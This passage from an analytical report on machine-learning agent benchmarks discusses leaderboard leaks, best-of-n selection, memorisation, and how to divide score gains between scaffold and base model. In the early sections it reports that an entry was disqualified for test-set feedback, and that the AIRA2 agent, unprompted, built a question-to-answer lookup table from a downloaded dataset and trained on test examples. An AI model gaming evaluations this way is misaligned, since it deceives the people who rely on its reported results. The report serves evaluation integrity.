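Two entries have a tick, Disarray (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%). Subtracting four medals from each lowers their scores to 72.4% and 57.3%. The known leaks therefore can't explain why Disarray was so far ahead of the other agents of February 2026, none of which had passed 63%. Its lead was largest in the High tier, where it won medals in 71.1% of runs and no other leaderboard entry exceeded 47%.

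A more serious problem came to light later. In May 2026, the developer warlockee (2026) wrote in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* that the leaderboard now listed Disarray in a separate table, disqualified for "test-set feedback". This means the agent received information from the hidden test answers while it was still working, which could raise its score in any of the 75 competitions. Toledo and colleagues' experiments, in which selection by test score added 9 to 13 points, suggest that the effect can be large. Teams that submit results now have to confirm that their scaffold gives the agent no such information.

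OpenAI has known about some of the faults since 2025 but decided not to fix them one at a time, because new scores on corrected competitions would not be comparable with old ones. It planned to release all the fixes together in a second version of MLE-bench and add a leaderboard column to distinguish the two sets of results. The new version was to join *Frontier Evals*, OpenAI's collection of tests for its most capable models. In October 2025 the collection's only other benchmarks were PaperBench and SWE-Lancer.

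The second version does not appear to have been released since. OpenAI paused submissions to the leaderboard on 24 April 2026, according to warlockee. In August, ScienceFlow's developers still had to apply the speech-recognition correction themselves. Papers from the second half of 2026 therefore report scores on the original benchmark, which still has its faults, and compare them with the paused leaderboard.

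Agents with internet access can also find answers outside the benchmark's files. After AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench, Hambardzumyan and colleagues inspected its code and had concerns about five of the 11 results. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table that matched test questions to their answers, and scored a perfect 1.0, while the published record was 0.78. On a language task, it trained on examples that included the test set. On a third task, it used a coding model that had probably been trained on the test problems. Nobody had told the agent to cheat, and it was impossible to tell these results from the six legitimate ones by their scores alone.

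### Results that teams run and select themselves

For every leaderboard entry since October 2024, the team that built the agent ran the benchmark on its own machines and submitted the grading reports. This is reasonable for such an expensive benchmark, but readers have to trust each team to follow the rules.

The submission from warlockee shows how easily a reported score can be wrong. warlockee reported that Orze, an open-source agent, won medals in 20 of the 22 Lite competitions (90.9%) in a single run with one H100. But the results omit the New York taxi fare competition, a Lite competition in which Orze won no medal. They instead include Orze's gold medal in Spaceship Titanic, which isn't among the benchmark's 75 competitions. With the official list, the score is 19 of 22, or 86.4%. In the submission, warlockee disclosed the missing taxi result and attributed it to a grading error. The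 submission was still awaiting OpenAI's decision when warlockee posted it, so this score didn't enter the leaderboard.

Selecting the best of many attempts can raise a score much more. Suppose an agent runs a competition n times and wins a medal in c of them. The chance that at least one of k runs, picked at random, won a medal is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent wins in two of 16 runs, one attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, but eight attempts include a medal 77% of the time. Averaged over all competitions, this is the measure with which Chan and colleagues showed that eight attempts doubled o1-preview's rate. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one.

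A real entrant would get only part of this gain, because they would have to choose an attempt without seeing the test scores. Results that count the best-graded attempt, such as Praxist's 80.0%, leave out that step. The difference is small for agents that perform consistently across runs. ScienceFlow won 72.0% of competitions in at least one of three runs, less than two points above its single-run average.

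### Old competitions and new tools

All 75 competitions took place before OpenAI built the benchmark, and Kaggle users have published winning solutions for many of them. A base model may have learned those solutions during training, in which case its medals partly reflect memory. To check for this, Chan and colleagues measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition, using the average probability it gave to each word fragment in the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity didn't correlate with performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognize, and the medal rate hardly changed (8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the originals).

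Those results apply to a 2024 model that won few medals, and the benchmark's developers have never claimed that their result would hold for later models. Newer models have had two more years of public discussion to learn from, including other teams' code for MLE-bench itself. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company dropped another well-known test, a set of software bugs, because higher scores increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

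Memorized solutions could explain part of the difference between an older model and a newer one. They are a less obvious explanation for gains after release, because the model's weights are fixed by then, but a better scaffold could still get the model to reproduce more of what it memorized. Hambardzumyan and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, since a longer search gives an agent more chances to recall a known solution. Repeating the rewriting experiment with a 2026 agent would be a cheap way to find out how much this matters.

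Agents also have tools that the human contestants lacked. Entrants in a 2014 competition had to find where a word was missing from a sentence and fill it in. AIRA2 beat every human team by adapting RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that had already been trained to predict missing words. In a 2020 competition on labelling museum objects, AIRA2 reached the 91st percentile by combining two image models released after the competition ended.

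This makes agents look too good in comparisons with people, but it explains less of the rise since 2024. AIDE could already use RoBERTa-large in October 2024, yet most of its runs ended without a medal. Agents have since become better at choosing and adapting such models, which is part of a machine learning engineer's job. However, some image and language models are newer than AIDE's first runs, and the agents of 2026 may have won a few medals because of them.

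### Medals and percentile ranks

The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. CobraAgent, from the Dalpha Team, used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller Gemini model and one GPU. On MLE-bench-30, it won more medals than AIRA2 did with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, but had a much lower percentile rank.

| | CobraAgent | AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 78.9% | 72.2% |
| Silver or gold | 53.3% | 65.6% |
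| Gold | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Percentile rank | 72.7 | 81.5 |

CobraAgent often only just reached a medal, with about a quarter of its runs ending in bronze, compared with 7% of AIRA2's. Some of its runs without a medal must also have gone very badly. If each agent's medal-winning runs averaged the 90th percentile, CobraAgent's other runs would average about the 8th percentile and AIRA2's about the 59th. The true averages will differ because AIRA2 won more golds, but when AIRA2 missed a medal, it was clearly closer to one on average.

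The medal gap, six medals in 90 runs, is also the less certain of the two. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give CobraAgent's rate a standard error of 1.1 points and AIRA2's 4.7, but these aren't comparable. The first apparently reflects only how much three complete passes differed, while the second treats all 90 runs as separate results. If the second method is used for both agents, the 6.7-point difference has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so chance could easily produce it. AIRA2's lead of 8.8 percentile points is stronger evidence, although AIRA2 had eight GPUs.

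Medal cutoffs magnify noise because a tiny change in score can decide whether an agent gets a medal. Suppose an agent scores so close to the bronze threshold in ten of the 75 competitions that it has an even chance of a medal in each. Its medal rate would then vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, even if its skill never changed. Several new leaderboard records beat the previous one by about that much.

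Percentile rank has no cutoff, but a small improvement in score can still raise it a lot. In three of the Lite competitions, two from Kaggle's Tabular Playground series and one on toxic comments, the top and median scores are almost the same. An agent in one of these can pass half the competitors with an improvement that would make no practical difference.

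## Dividing the rise between scaffold and model

Better scaffolds and newer base models caused the part of the rise on MLE-bench that hardware, running time and leaked answers don't explain. Simple subtraction often can't divide this part between the two, because the number of points a new scaffold adds can vary from model to model.

S(s, m) is the score of scaffold s with base model m. Suppose a team replaces scaffold s0 with s1 and model m0 with m1, so the score goes from S(s0, m0) to S(s1, m1). If the team changes the scaffold first, the scaffold's part of the rise is S(s1, m0) − S(s0, m0), its gain with the old model. If the team changes the model first, the scaffold's part is S(s1, m1) − S(s0, m1), its gain with the new model. In both cases, the rest of the rise is the model's part.

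The two answers differ by the interaction:

I = S(s1, m1) − S(s1, m0) − S(s0, m1) + S(s0, m0)

I is positive when the new scaffold helps the new model more than it helped the old one, and zero when it helps both equally. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a common solution is to average them:

Scaffold effect = ½ [ S(s1, m0) − S(s0, m0) + S(s1, m1) − S(s0, m1) ]

Averaging the model's two gains in the same way gives the model effect, and the two effects add up to the whole rise. This method is known in game theory as the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain. It splits the interaction equally between scaffold and model by convention, regardless of what caused the interaction.

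With a large interaction, the average can be misleading. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 48 tasks built from machine learning research repositories. The paper reports these success rates for two models in two scaffolds, one adapted from the evaluation group METR and one, called ARG, by the benchmark's own developers:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modular (from METR) | 24.5% | 9.4% |
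| ARG | 19.8% | 49.0% |

Going from Claude Sonnet 4 in Modular to GPT-5 in ARG doubles the success rate, a rise of 24.5 points. If the scaffold changes first, the success rate falls 4.7 points, then rises 29.2 when the model changes, so the scaffold's share of the rise is −19%. If the model changes first, the rate falls 15.1 points, then rises 39.6 when the scaffold changes, so the scaffold's share is 162%. The two shares average 71%, but the average obscures the main finding, that GPT-5 did very well in ARG and badly in Modular. The interaction between scaffold and model is 44.3 points, more than the whole rise.

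### Two paths through the leaderboard

Few pairs of entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard differ only in the scaffold or only in the model. Two short chains of these pairs can be joined into paths in which the scaffold changes first and the model second.

| | AIDE to R&D-Agent | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold, old model | 17.12 (o1-preview) | 43.56 (Gemini-2.5-Pro) |
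| New scaffold, old model | 22.40 (o1-preview) | 59.56 (Gemini-2.5-Pro) |
| New scaffold, new model | 35.11 (GPT-5) | 64.44 (Gemini-3-Pro-Preview) |
| Gain from the scaffold | 5.28 | 16.00 |
| Gain from the model | 12.71 | 4.88 |
| Scaffold's share of the rise | 29% | 77% |

The scaffold gets credit for less than a third of the rise on one path and more than three-quarters on the other. The choice of path can therefore support either the claim that scaffolds matter a lot or the claim that they matter little.

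Random variation between runs is too small to be the reason, since the 29% has a standard error of about four percentage points, based on the errors the teams reported. Differences in conditions could matter more, since R&D-Agent had half as much time with GPT-5 and Baidu may have changed its scaffold along with the model.

Medal rates can't go above 100%, so a point gained at 60% may represent more progress than a point gained at 20%. Log-odds allow for this. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a medal rate p, a rise from 80% to 90% is twice as large as one from 50% to 60%. The scaffold contributes 0.335 of the 0.963 rise in log-odds on the first path, or 35%, and 76% of the rise on the second. The choice of scale makes little difference here, mostly because neither path comes close to 0% or 100%.

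### The missing cell

Both paths use only one of the two possible orders. The other order for the first path requires a score for AIDE with GPT-5, and the leaderboard has none. If that score is x, the order-averaged scaffold share is

½ [ 5.28 + (35.11 − x) ] / 17.99

Suppose x, the score of AIDE with GPT-5, lies between the scores at the start and end of the path. If x is 17.12, GPT-5 outperforms o1-preview only with a better scaffold, and the scaffold's share is 65%. If x is 35.11, GPT-5 performs equally well in both scaffolds, and the share falls to 15%. With no interaction, x would be 29.83 and the share would stay at 29%.

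For the second path, the missing score is Famou-Agent's first version with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, and the same calculation gives a share between 38% and 88%. Both ranges are 50 percentage points wide. A single missing score leaves a range this wide whatever the other scores are, because it determines one of the two terms in the average, and that term can be anything from none of the rise to all of it.

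The two ranges overlap between 38% and 65%. The paths looked like opposites, but both are compatible with, say, an even split.

The missing score could also lie outside the range. ML-Master scored lower with GPT-5 than with the older DeepSeek-R1. If AIDE also scored lower with GPT-5 than with an older model, the scaffold's share would be above 65%.

The closest published results come from Chen and colleagues at Google, who ran AIDE on all 75 competitions with two Gemini models. AIDE won medals in 23.1% of runs with Gemini-2.5-Pro, released five months before GPT-5, and in 32.4% with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, released three months after it. If AIDE with GPT-5 would score between those figures, the scaffold's share of the first path is between 22% and 48%. That range is narrower than 15% to 65%, but release dates are a rough guide to how well a model will do in a particular scaffold. Chen and colleagues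 also used a larger GPU (an A100 with 40 GB) than the benchmark's default.

The scaffold's share of the rise depends on the starting point almost as much as on the missing cell. On MLE-bench Lite, the first path (from 35.9% through 48.2% to 68.2%) gives the scaffold 38% of the rise. Starting instead from the 7.6% that Jiang and colleagues measured without AIDE raises that share to 67%. o1-preview failed to produce a valid submission in 36% of runs without AIDE and 8% with it, so part of the larger share comes from fixing basic failures that any decent scaffold would fix.

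### Grids with no missing cells

Chen and colleagues also ran AIRA-dojo and their own MARS with the same two models. All six combinations of scaffold and model had 24 hours, one A100 and three runs per competition, which makes this the best small grid available for the full benchmark.

| Scaffold | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% | 9.3 |
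| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% | 13.4 |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% | 12.9 |

With every cell filled, both orders can be calculated for any pair of scaffolds. In each case below, the model changes from Gemini-2.5-Pro to Gemini-3-Pro-Preview.

| Change of scaffold | Total rise | Scaffold share, scaffold first | Scaffold share, model first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE to AIRA-dojo | 14.7 | 9% | 37% | 23% |
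| AIRA-dojo to MARS | 31.6 | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| AIDE to MARS | 32.9 | 61% | 72% | 66% |

In log-odds, the averages are 22%, 58% and 66%. The models and machines are the same in all three rows, but the scaffold's share ranges from 23% to 66% because it depends on how much better the new scaffold is than the old one. A single figure for the contribution of scaffolds leaves out this dependence.

The interactions between scaffold and model are small. The largest, 4.1 points between AIDE and AIRA-dojo, has a standard error of about 3.8, so it could easily be zero. If it is real, it seems to come from a difference in valid submission rates. With the newer model, AIRA-dojo's rate rose from 83.6% to 98.2%, while AIDE's stayed close to 83%. Among valid submissions, the two scaffolds won medals about equally often with the newer model (39% for AIDE and 38% for AIRA-dojo).

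Chen and colleagues built MARS and ran its two rivals themselves, so MARS may have been tuned more. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, the 24-hour runs of MARS also cost 55% more than AIRA-dojo's, so some of its "scaffold effect" could come from buying more of the model's output. But the extra spending can't explain MARS's whole lead, because a four-hour version still won medals in 28.4% of runs, more than either rival did in 24 hours, at about a quarter of AIRA-dojo's cost.

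Adding the October 2024 result to this grid gives a longer path, from AIDE with o1-preview (17.1%) to AIDE with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (32.4%) to MARS with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (56.0%). The model changes first on this path and accounts for 39% of the rise, while the scaffold accounts for 61%. There is no score for MARS with o1-preview, so the scaffold's share, averaged over both orders of change, could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The first two results also came from different machines, which adds some error, though extra hardware did little for AIDE in 2024. This path covers most of the rise since the benchmark's release and is consistent with large contributions from both the model and the scaffold.

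Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested a far larger grid of models and scaffolds in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They ran six base models in two families of scaffold, AIDE and AIRA, on all 75 competitions, with 10 to 20 runs per competition, for a total of 11,000 runs and 264,000 GPU-hours. The paper gives medal rates only as points on scatter plots, so a reader can't calculate a reliable scaffold effect from it.

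The plots show two separate groups of agents. Those that used o3 or OpenAI's open-weight models (gpt-oss, in two sizes) did better than those that used Llama Maverick, Devstral or CWM. The groups divide by model, not by scaffold, which suggests that the gap between the stronger and weaker models was larger than the gap between the scaffolds. But the two scaffold families are closely related. If the grid had included a scaffold as far ahead of AIDE as MARS is, the groups might not have separated so clearly.

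Audran-Reiss and colleagues mainly studied whether agents do better when their ideas are more varied, but their results also suggest one way that scaffold and model can interact. They looked at the types of model each agent planned to train in its first drafts (up to five per run). The three stronger base models proposed 3.5 different types on average, and the three weaker ones 2.8. The scaffold also affected the variety. With o3, AIDE proposed either decision trees or convolutional networks in 70% of its drafts, while one version of AIRA spread a similar share over four types.

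The researchers then tested whether more varied ideas cause better results. On MLE-bench Lite, with DeepSeek-R1, they rewrote AIRA's prompts to request similar ideas instead of different ones. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with greedy search and 8.4 with tree search. They estimate that about half of the fall came from two text-normalization competitions, where the less varied agents kept trying the language model T5 and running out of time. A base model that varies its ideas without prompting might gain less from a scaffold whose prompts encourage variety, in which case the scaffold effect would shrink as models improve. The experiment didn't test this because it used only one base model.

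### Splits of variance on coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks have many more public results than MLE-bench, enough for a statistical model to estimate how much agents' abilities vary with the base model and how much with the scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, did this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test takers are agents, and the log-odds that an agent solves a task are

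model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

The pair term is the part of an agent's ability that its model and scaffold don't explain separately. It includes the interaction between the two, but also random variation between runs and any differences that the labels don't record, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

The main dataset was 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix real software issues. Bulut then repeated the analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, usually using five attempts at each task.

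| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, runs with one named model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% in the first row is unreliable. Of the 111 models in that data, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, it's impossible to tell from their results how much each contributed. The split for those runs depends mostly on the statistical model's starting assumptions about how much models and scaffolds vary.

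To get around this, Bulut repeatedly removed every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until only the connected core remained. The core's split of 81% for the model and 14% for the scaffold rests on more informative data, but on only ten models and ten scaffolds. The 95% intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold, so even a scaffold share of 38% isn't quite ruled out. Terminal-Bench has much narrower intervals, 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the scaffold, because more of its models appear in several scaffolds.

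The pair term is small in every row, but it can matter a lot for a particular agent. A scaffold by the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result in the core, 53%. The same scaffold reached 26% with GPT-4o, while two others reached 38% to 39% with that model. Bad data can also look like an interaction between scaffold and model. Two of the public result files did not match their reported scores, and including them would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

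Bulut also tested how well the statistical model predicts the score of a model and scaffold combination it hasn't seen, which is the same problem as filling in the missing cell. When both the model and the scaffold had appeared in other combinations, the prediction was off by an average of 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Using the average of the same model's other runs was about as accurate (off by 7.2 and 4.9 points).

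If effects add up in log-odds, AIDE with GPT-5 would score about 28% on the first MLE-bench path, and the scaffold's share of the rise, averaged over the order of the changes, would be 35%. An error of seven points in the predicted score would move that share to 15% or 54%, depending on the direction. So even a prediction as accurate as those on SWE-bench Verified would leave the division between scaffold and model mostly uncertain.

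### The case that scaffolds matter more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) reach the opposite conclusion in their position paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination.

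| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in the prompt and doesn't retry a tool that fails. The improved scaffold condenses the history, simplifies the tool descriptions and retries failed tools. The full scaffold also checks the agent's work at every step and can return to an earlier state. Scores changed by 8.5 to 13.0 points when the same model used a different scaffold, and by 2.5 to 5.0 points when a different model used the same scaffold.

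Zhang and colleagues measured the variance across scaffolds for each model and the variance across models for each scaffold. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. Splitting the total variance in the same nine scores attributes about 88% to the scaffold, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction between them. Bulut found nearly the opposite split on Terminal-Bench.

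The order of two models also reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one result out of 200, so they are weak evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold.

The public results they cite also show large scaffold effects. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. For general-assistant questions, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) cites accuracy gaps between scaffolds of up to 28 points from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). That comparison ran all five of its models with reasoning mode off, which may have left more for the scaffold to do.

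The result of Wang and colleagues' own experiment falls between the two extremes. They ran each of five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on the same 107 medical tasks, three times per task, for 8,025 runs. Unlike the public leaderboards, this design has no missing combinations of model and scaffold. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and no scaffold was best for every model and type of task.

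They also proved that the interaction adds the same amount to both of the averages that Zhang and colleagues use, so which average is larger depends only on the separate effects of the scaffold and the model. The interaction also moves the ratio between the averages closer to one. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, removing it raises the ratio from 7.8 to about 30.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for open-weight models, the choice of scaffold changed the cost more than the accuracy. The paper used a cleaned version of SWE-bench Pro, on which the agents in the main results solved 87.2% to 99.4% of the tasks. The main results can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, because each model appears in only one scaffold.

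### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers included. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were nearly the same (44.6 to 45.4), so differences between them were bound to account for little of the variance. The agents in Bulut's SWE-bench data, which runs from October 2023 to September 2026, solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks. With models that far apart, the model's share was bound to be large.

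The variance between scaffolds likewise depends on which scaffolds are chosen. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold is deliberately poor, which increases this variance, whereas most scaffolds on a public leaderboard are ones that a team thought good enough to submit.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be "in tension" with item-response studies if those consistently found less variance between scaffolds than between models. Bulut later found this on both benchmarks. But the thesis only covers models of similar ability, and Bulut's data covers models of very different ability, so both can be right. The scaffold probably matters more to someone choosing between this month's three leading models, while the model matters more to someone choosing between one from 2023 and one from 2026.

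A better scaffold also adds fewer points when scores are already near the ceiling, which matters especially for SWE-Bench Pro V2. In Bulut's Terminal-Bench results, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average adds 0.47 to the log-odds of solving a task. That would raise a 50% success rate to about 62%, but a 95% success rate to only about 97%, a gain about one-sixth as large in points.

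That example also shows how a share of variance can mislead about the size of an effect. Scaffolds account for only 8% of the variance on Terminal-Bench, yet a good one adds 12 percentage points to the agent's chance of solving a task it would otherwise solve half the time. A model one standard deviation better than average would raise the same chance from 50% to about 82%. The model's effect is therefore roughly three times the scaffold's in log-odds, but its share of the variance is eleven times as large (88% against 8%) because variance is measured in squared units.

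A more basic reason not to read these shares as shares of progress is that variance measures how much a set of agents differ from one another, while progress is the difference between an earlier agent and a later one. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% in one year, all using the only scaffold available. The next year everyone moves to a better scaffold, and the same models score 40%, 50% and 60%. Within each year, the models account for all of the variance because every agent uses the same scaffold, but the scaffold accounts for all of the progress between the two years. Pooling the two years would attribute 77% of the variance to the scaffold, which still understates its share of the progress.

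So Bulut's figures neither contradict nor support the 61% or 77% attributed to scaffolds on some MLE-bench paths. Bulut also points out that teams choose their models and scaffolds together, so none of the estimated effects is causal. If the best teams tend to use the newest models, some of what looks like the model's effect could be due to the team's skill.

A fixed reference scaffold would help with all of this. Terminal-Bench's developers ran many models in a scaffold, Terminus 2, and Bulut used those runs to check model effects estimated without them. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. MLE-bench has no equivalent. AIDE came close in 2024, when OpenAI ran four models in it, but the leaderboard has no AIDE entry with a newer model.

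Measuring the missing score on the first path would take three passes of AIDE with GPT-5, or 5,400 GPU-hours at the default allowance. A smaller test might be enough. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that 25 tasks, chosen one at a time to suit the agent's level, predicted its score on all 500 to within 3.2 points on average. Running 25 of MLE-bench's competitions would take 600 GPU-hours per pass. If the method worked as well there, an error of 3.2 points in the missing score would move the scaffold's share by about nine percentage points, whereas the present estimates of that share span 50.

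## Post-release gains on other ML research benchmarks

Several teams designed their MLE-bench scaffolds with Kaggle in mind. On other research benchmarks, changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed also changes the score, sometimes for the worse. Most of this evidence comes from researchers who compared scaffolds at a single point in time, so it shows how much a released model's score can change, but not how quickly outside teams changed it.

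### Replicating papers and competing with experts

PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark, gives an agent a machine learning paper and has it write code from scratch to reproduce the results. It covers 20 papers, and a language model grades each attempt against a detailed rubric. *PaperBench* (2025) reports scores for three models in two scaffolds. In BasicAgent, the model uses tools in a loop and can end its attempt early. IterativeAgent removes that option and prompts the model to take one small step at a time.

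| Base model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |

Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about a quarter. Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent but trailed it by 8.3 with IterativeAgent, probably because IterativeAgent's prompts suit OpenAI's reasoning models. A version that only stopped Claude from finishing early might have raised its score too. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 added only 1.6 points.

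These models are long out of date, but the result still shows that a scaffold can raise one model's score by 11 points and lower another's. A developer therefore can't assume that the gain outsiders got from a rival's model will carry over to its own.

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven open-ended research engineering problems that human experts also attempted. Agents at the time beat the experts when both had two hours, but did worse when both had eight or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. It is hard to tell from RE-Bench how much scaffolds contribute to such progress because, as Zou and colleagues point out, every agent brings its own code editor and other tools.

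### Extra ideas and different search strategies

Scaffolds can also supply a model with ideas. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, tested whether this helps on seven problems from competitions at machine learning conferences. The problems include predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a trained model forget part of its training data ("unlearning"). The score is

100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

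so an agent that only matches the organisers' baseline gets 0, and one that matches the best human entry gets 100.

In the same MLAB scaffold, GPT-4o averaged 5.4 with no extra ideas, 7.1 with ideas o1 developed from the literature, and 3.5 with human ideas from leading papers and the top entrants' own reports. But each average covers only seven problems, and two of them can change the order of the three conditions.

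| GPT-4o in MLAB | All seven problems | Without rainfall | Without rainfall and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra ideas | 5.4 | −1.6 | 1.7 |
| Ideas from o1 | 7.1 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Human ideas | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

So neither kind of idea helped reliably, but the data don't show that human ideas hurt. The human ideas had already worked for people, which suggests that GPT-4o often failed to turn a good idea into working code. A stronger model might benefit more from them. Every figure is the best of eight attempts, so a typical attempt would have scored lower.

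Differences between models depend just as much on single problems. In MLAB, Gemini-exp-1206 had the highest average score, 9.3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, −5.2. But Claude scored −94.7 on unlearning. Without that problem, Claude would have averaged 9.7 and Gemini 9.9.

FML-bench has 18 problems, each starting from the code of an established method. In May 2026, Zou and colleagues used it to compare six agents running on the same base model. The choice of agent affected scores on some problems much more than it affected the average. On a task about protecting a model's training data from privacy attacks, for example, Autoresearch scored 0.575 and AIRA scored 0.011. Autoresearch, a simple greedy agent, ranked first on problems where small code changes often helped, but sixth of seven on problems where they rarely did, when Zou and colleagues' own agent was included.

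Each of the six agents had the outright highest score on at least one of the 18 problems. Taking the best agent for each problem would give an average score of 0.223, about 16% above the best single agent. That figure is optimistic because some of those wins were luck and nobody would know in advance which agent to pick.

### Beating published results

AIRS-Bench takes its 20 tasks from recent machine learning research rather than from Kaggle. AIRA2 legitimately beat the published results on six of them. Four of the six involved predicting molecular properties, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report improvements of 8% to 29% on these. For one property, AIRA2 combined two existing kinds of neural network and used them to correct the errors of a simple formula based on the molecule's composition. It also cut the error in forecasting ride-share demand by 10% and raised accuracy by 6% on a test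 of identifying what a pronoun refers to. On several other tasks it came close to the best published score, reaching 98.3% of it on a reading comprehension test.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about which of these wins are clean. It reports that every record-beating result on a language or code task raised at least one concern, but it lists the pronoun test, a language task, among the six clean wins.

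AIRA2's success shows that a scaffold first measured on Kaggle competitions can also do well on research problems, at least when they have a clear numerical score. It's unclear how much the scaffold contributed, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues report no run of the same model in a simpler scaffold on these tasks. AIRA2 also had eight H200 GPUs for about 72 hours per attempt, and a plain coding agent with the same compute might have beaten some of the same records.

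### Scaffolds from MLE-bench on medical images

Gains on MLE-bench most clearly failed to carry over in medical imaging. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) turned ten medical imaging competitions into 20 challenges, with tasks such as outlining structures in scans, detecting abnormalities and improving image quality. It tested AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent with versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Most of the agents' submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against the human entrants, even though two of the three agents had once held the MLE-bench record.

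Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of specialist knowledge and to engineering limitations. An earlier version of *ReX-MLE* (2025) reports that the agents often stopped training too early, managed their computing budget badly, prepared the images wrongly and checked their results in invalid ways. Only some of these mistakes have much to do with medicine. MLE-bench also has medical images, including those in the eye-disease competition in which ScienceFlow won medals, so the medical subject matter is unlikely to fully explain the failures.

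A more plausible explanation is that these scaffolds suit the format of a Kaggle competition. AIDE writes one script, gets one score and produces a table of predictions. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues chose not to use it for MLRC-Bench because their problems involve whole code repositories and outputs such as images. Long training runs on large scans also leave time for few experiments, so an agent that works by trying hundreds of programs loses its main advantage.

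This is good evidence that a high medal rate in 2025 overstated what those agents could do in a specialist field. It is weaker evidence about 2026 agents, because some of them address mistakes on the list. ScienceFlow's execution control deals with bad budgeting and AIRA2's hidden scoring deals with invalid checks, and neither agent was among the three that Kenia and colleagues tested.

Percentile rank also doesn't capture progress below the weakest human entry. An agent could go from a useless submission to one just behind that entry and stay in the 0th percentile, so the headline result wouldn't show whether a better scaffold had helped in this way. ReX-MLE is therefore better evidence of the level these agents had reached than of whether a released model's score can rise on the benchmark.

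### TasteVal and its fixed coding agent

All of the comparisons so far change the scaffold. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead fixes as much of the surrounding software as possible, so that any growth in scores comes from the models. It tests one research skill, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn had also both worked on MLE-bench.

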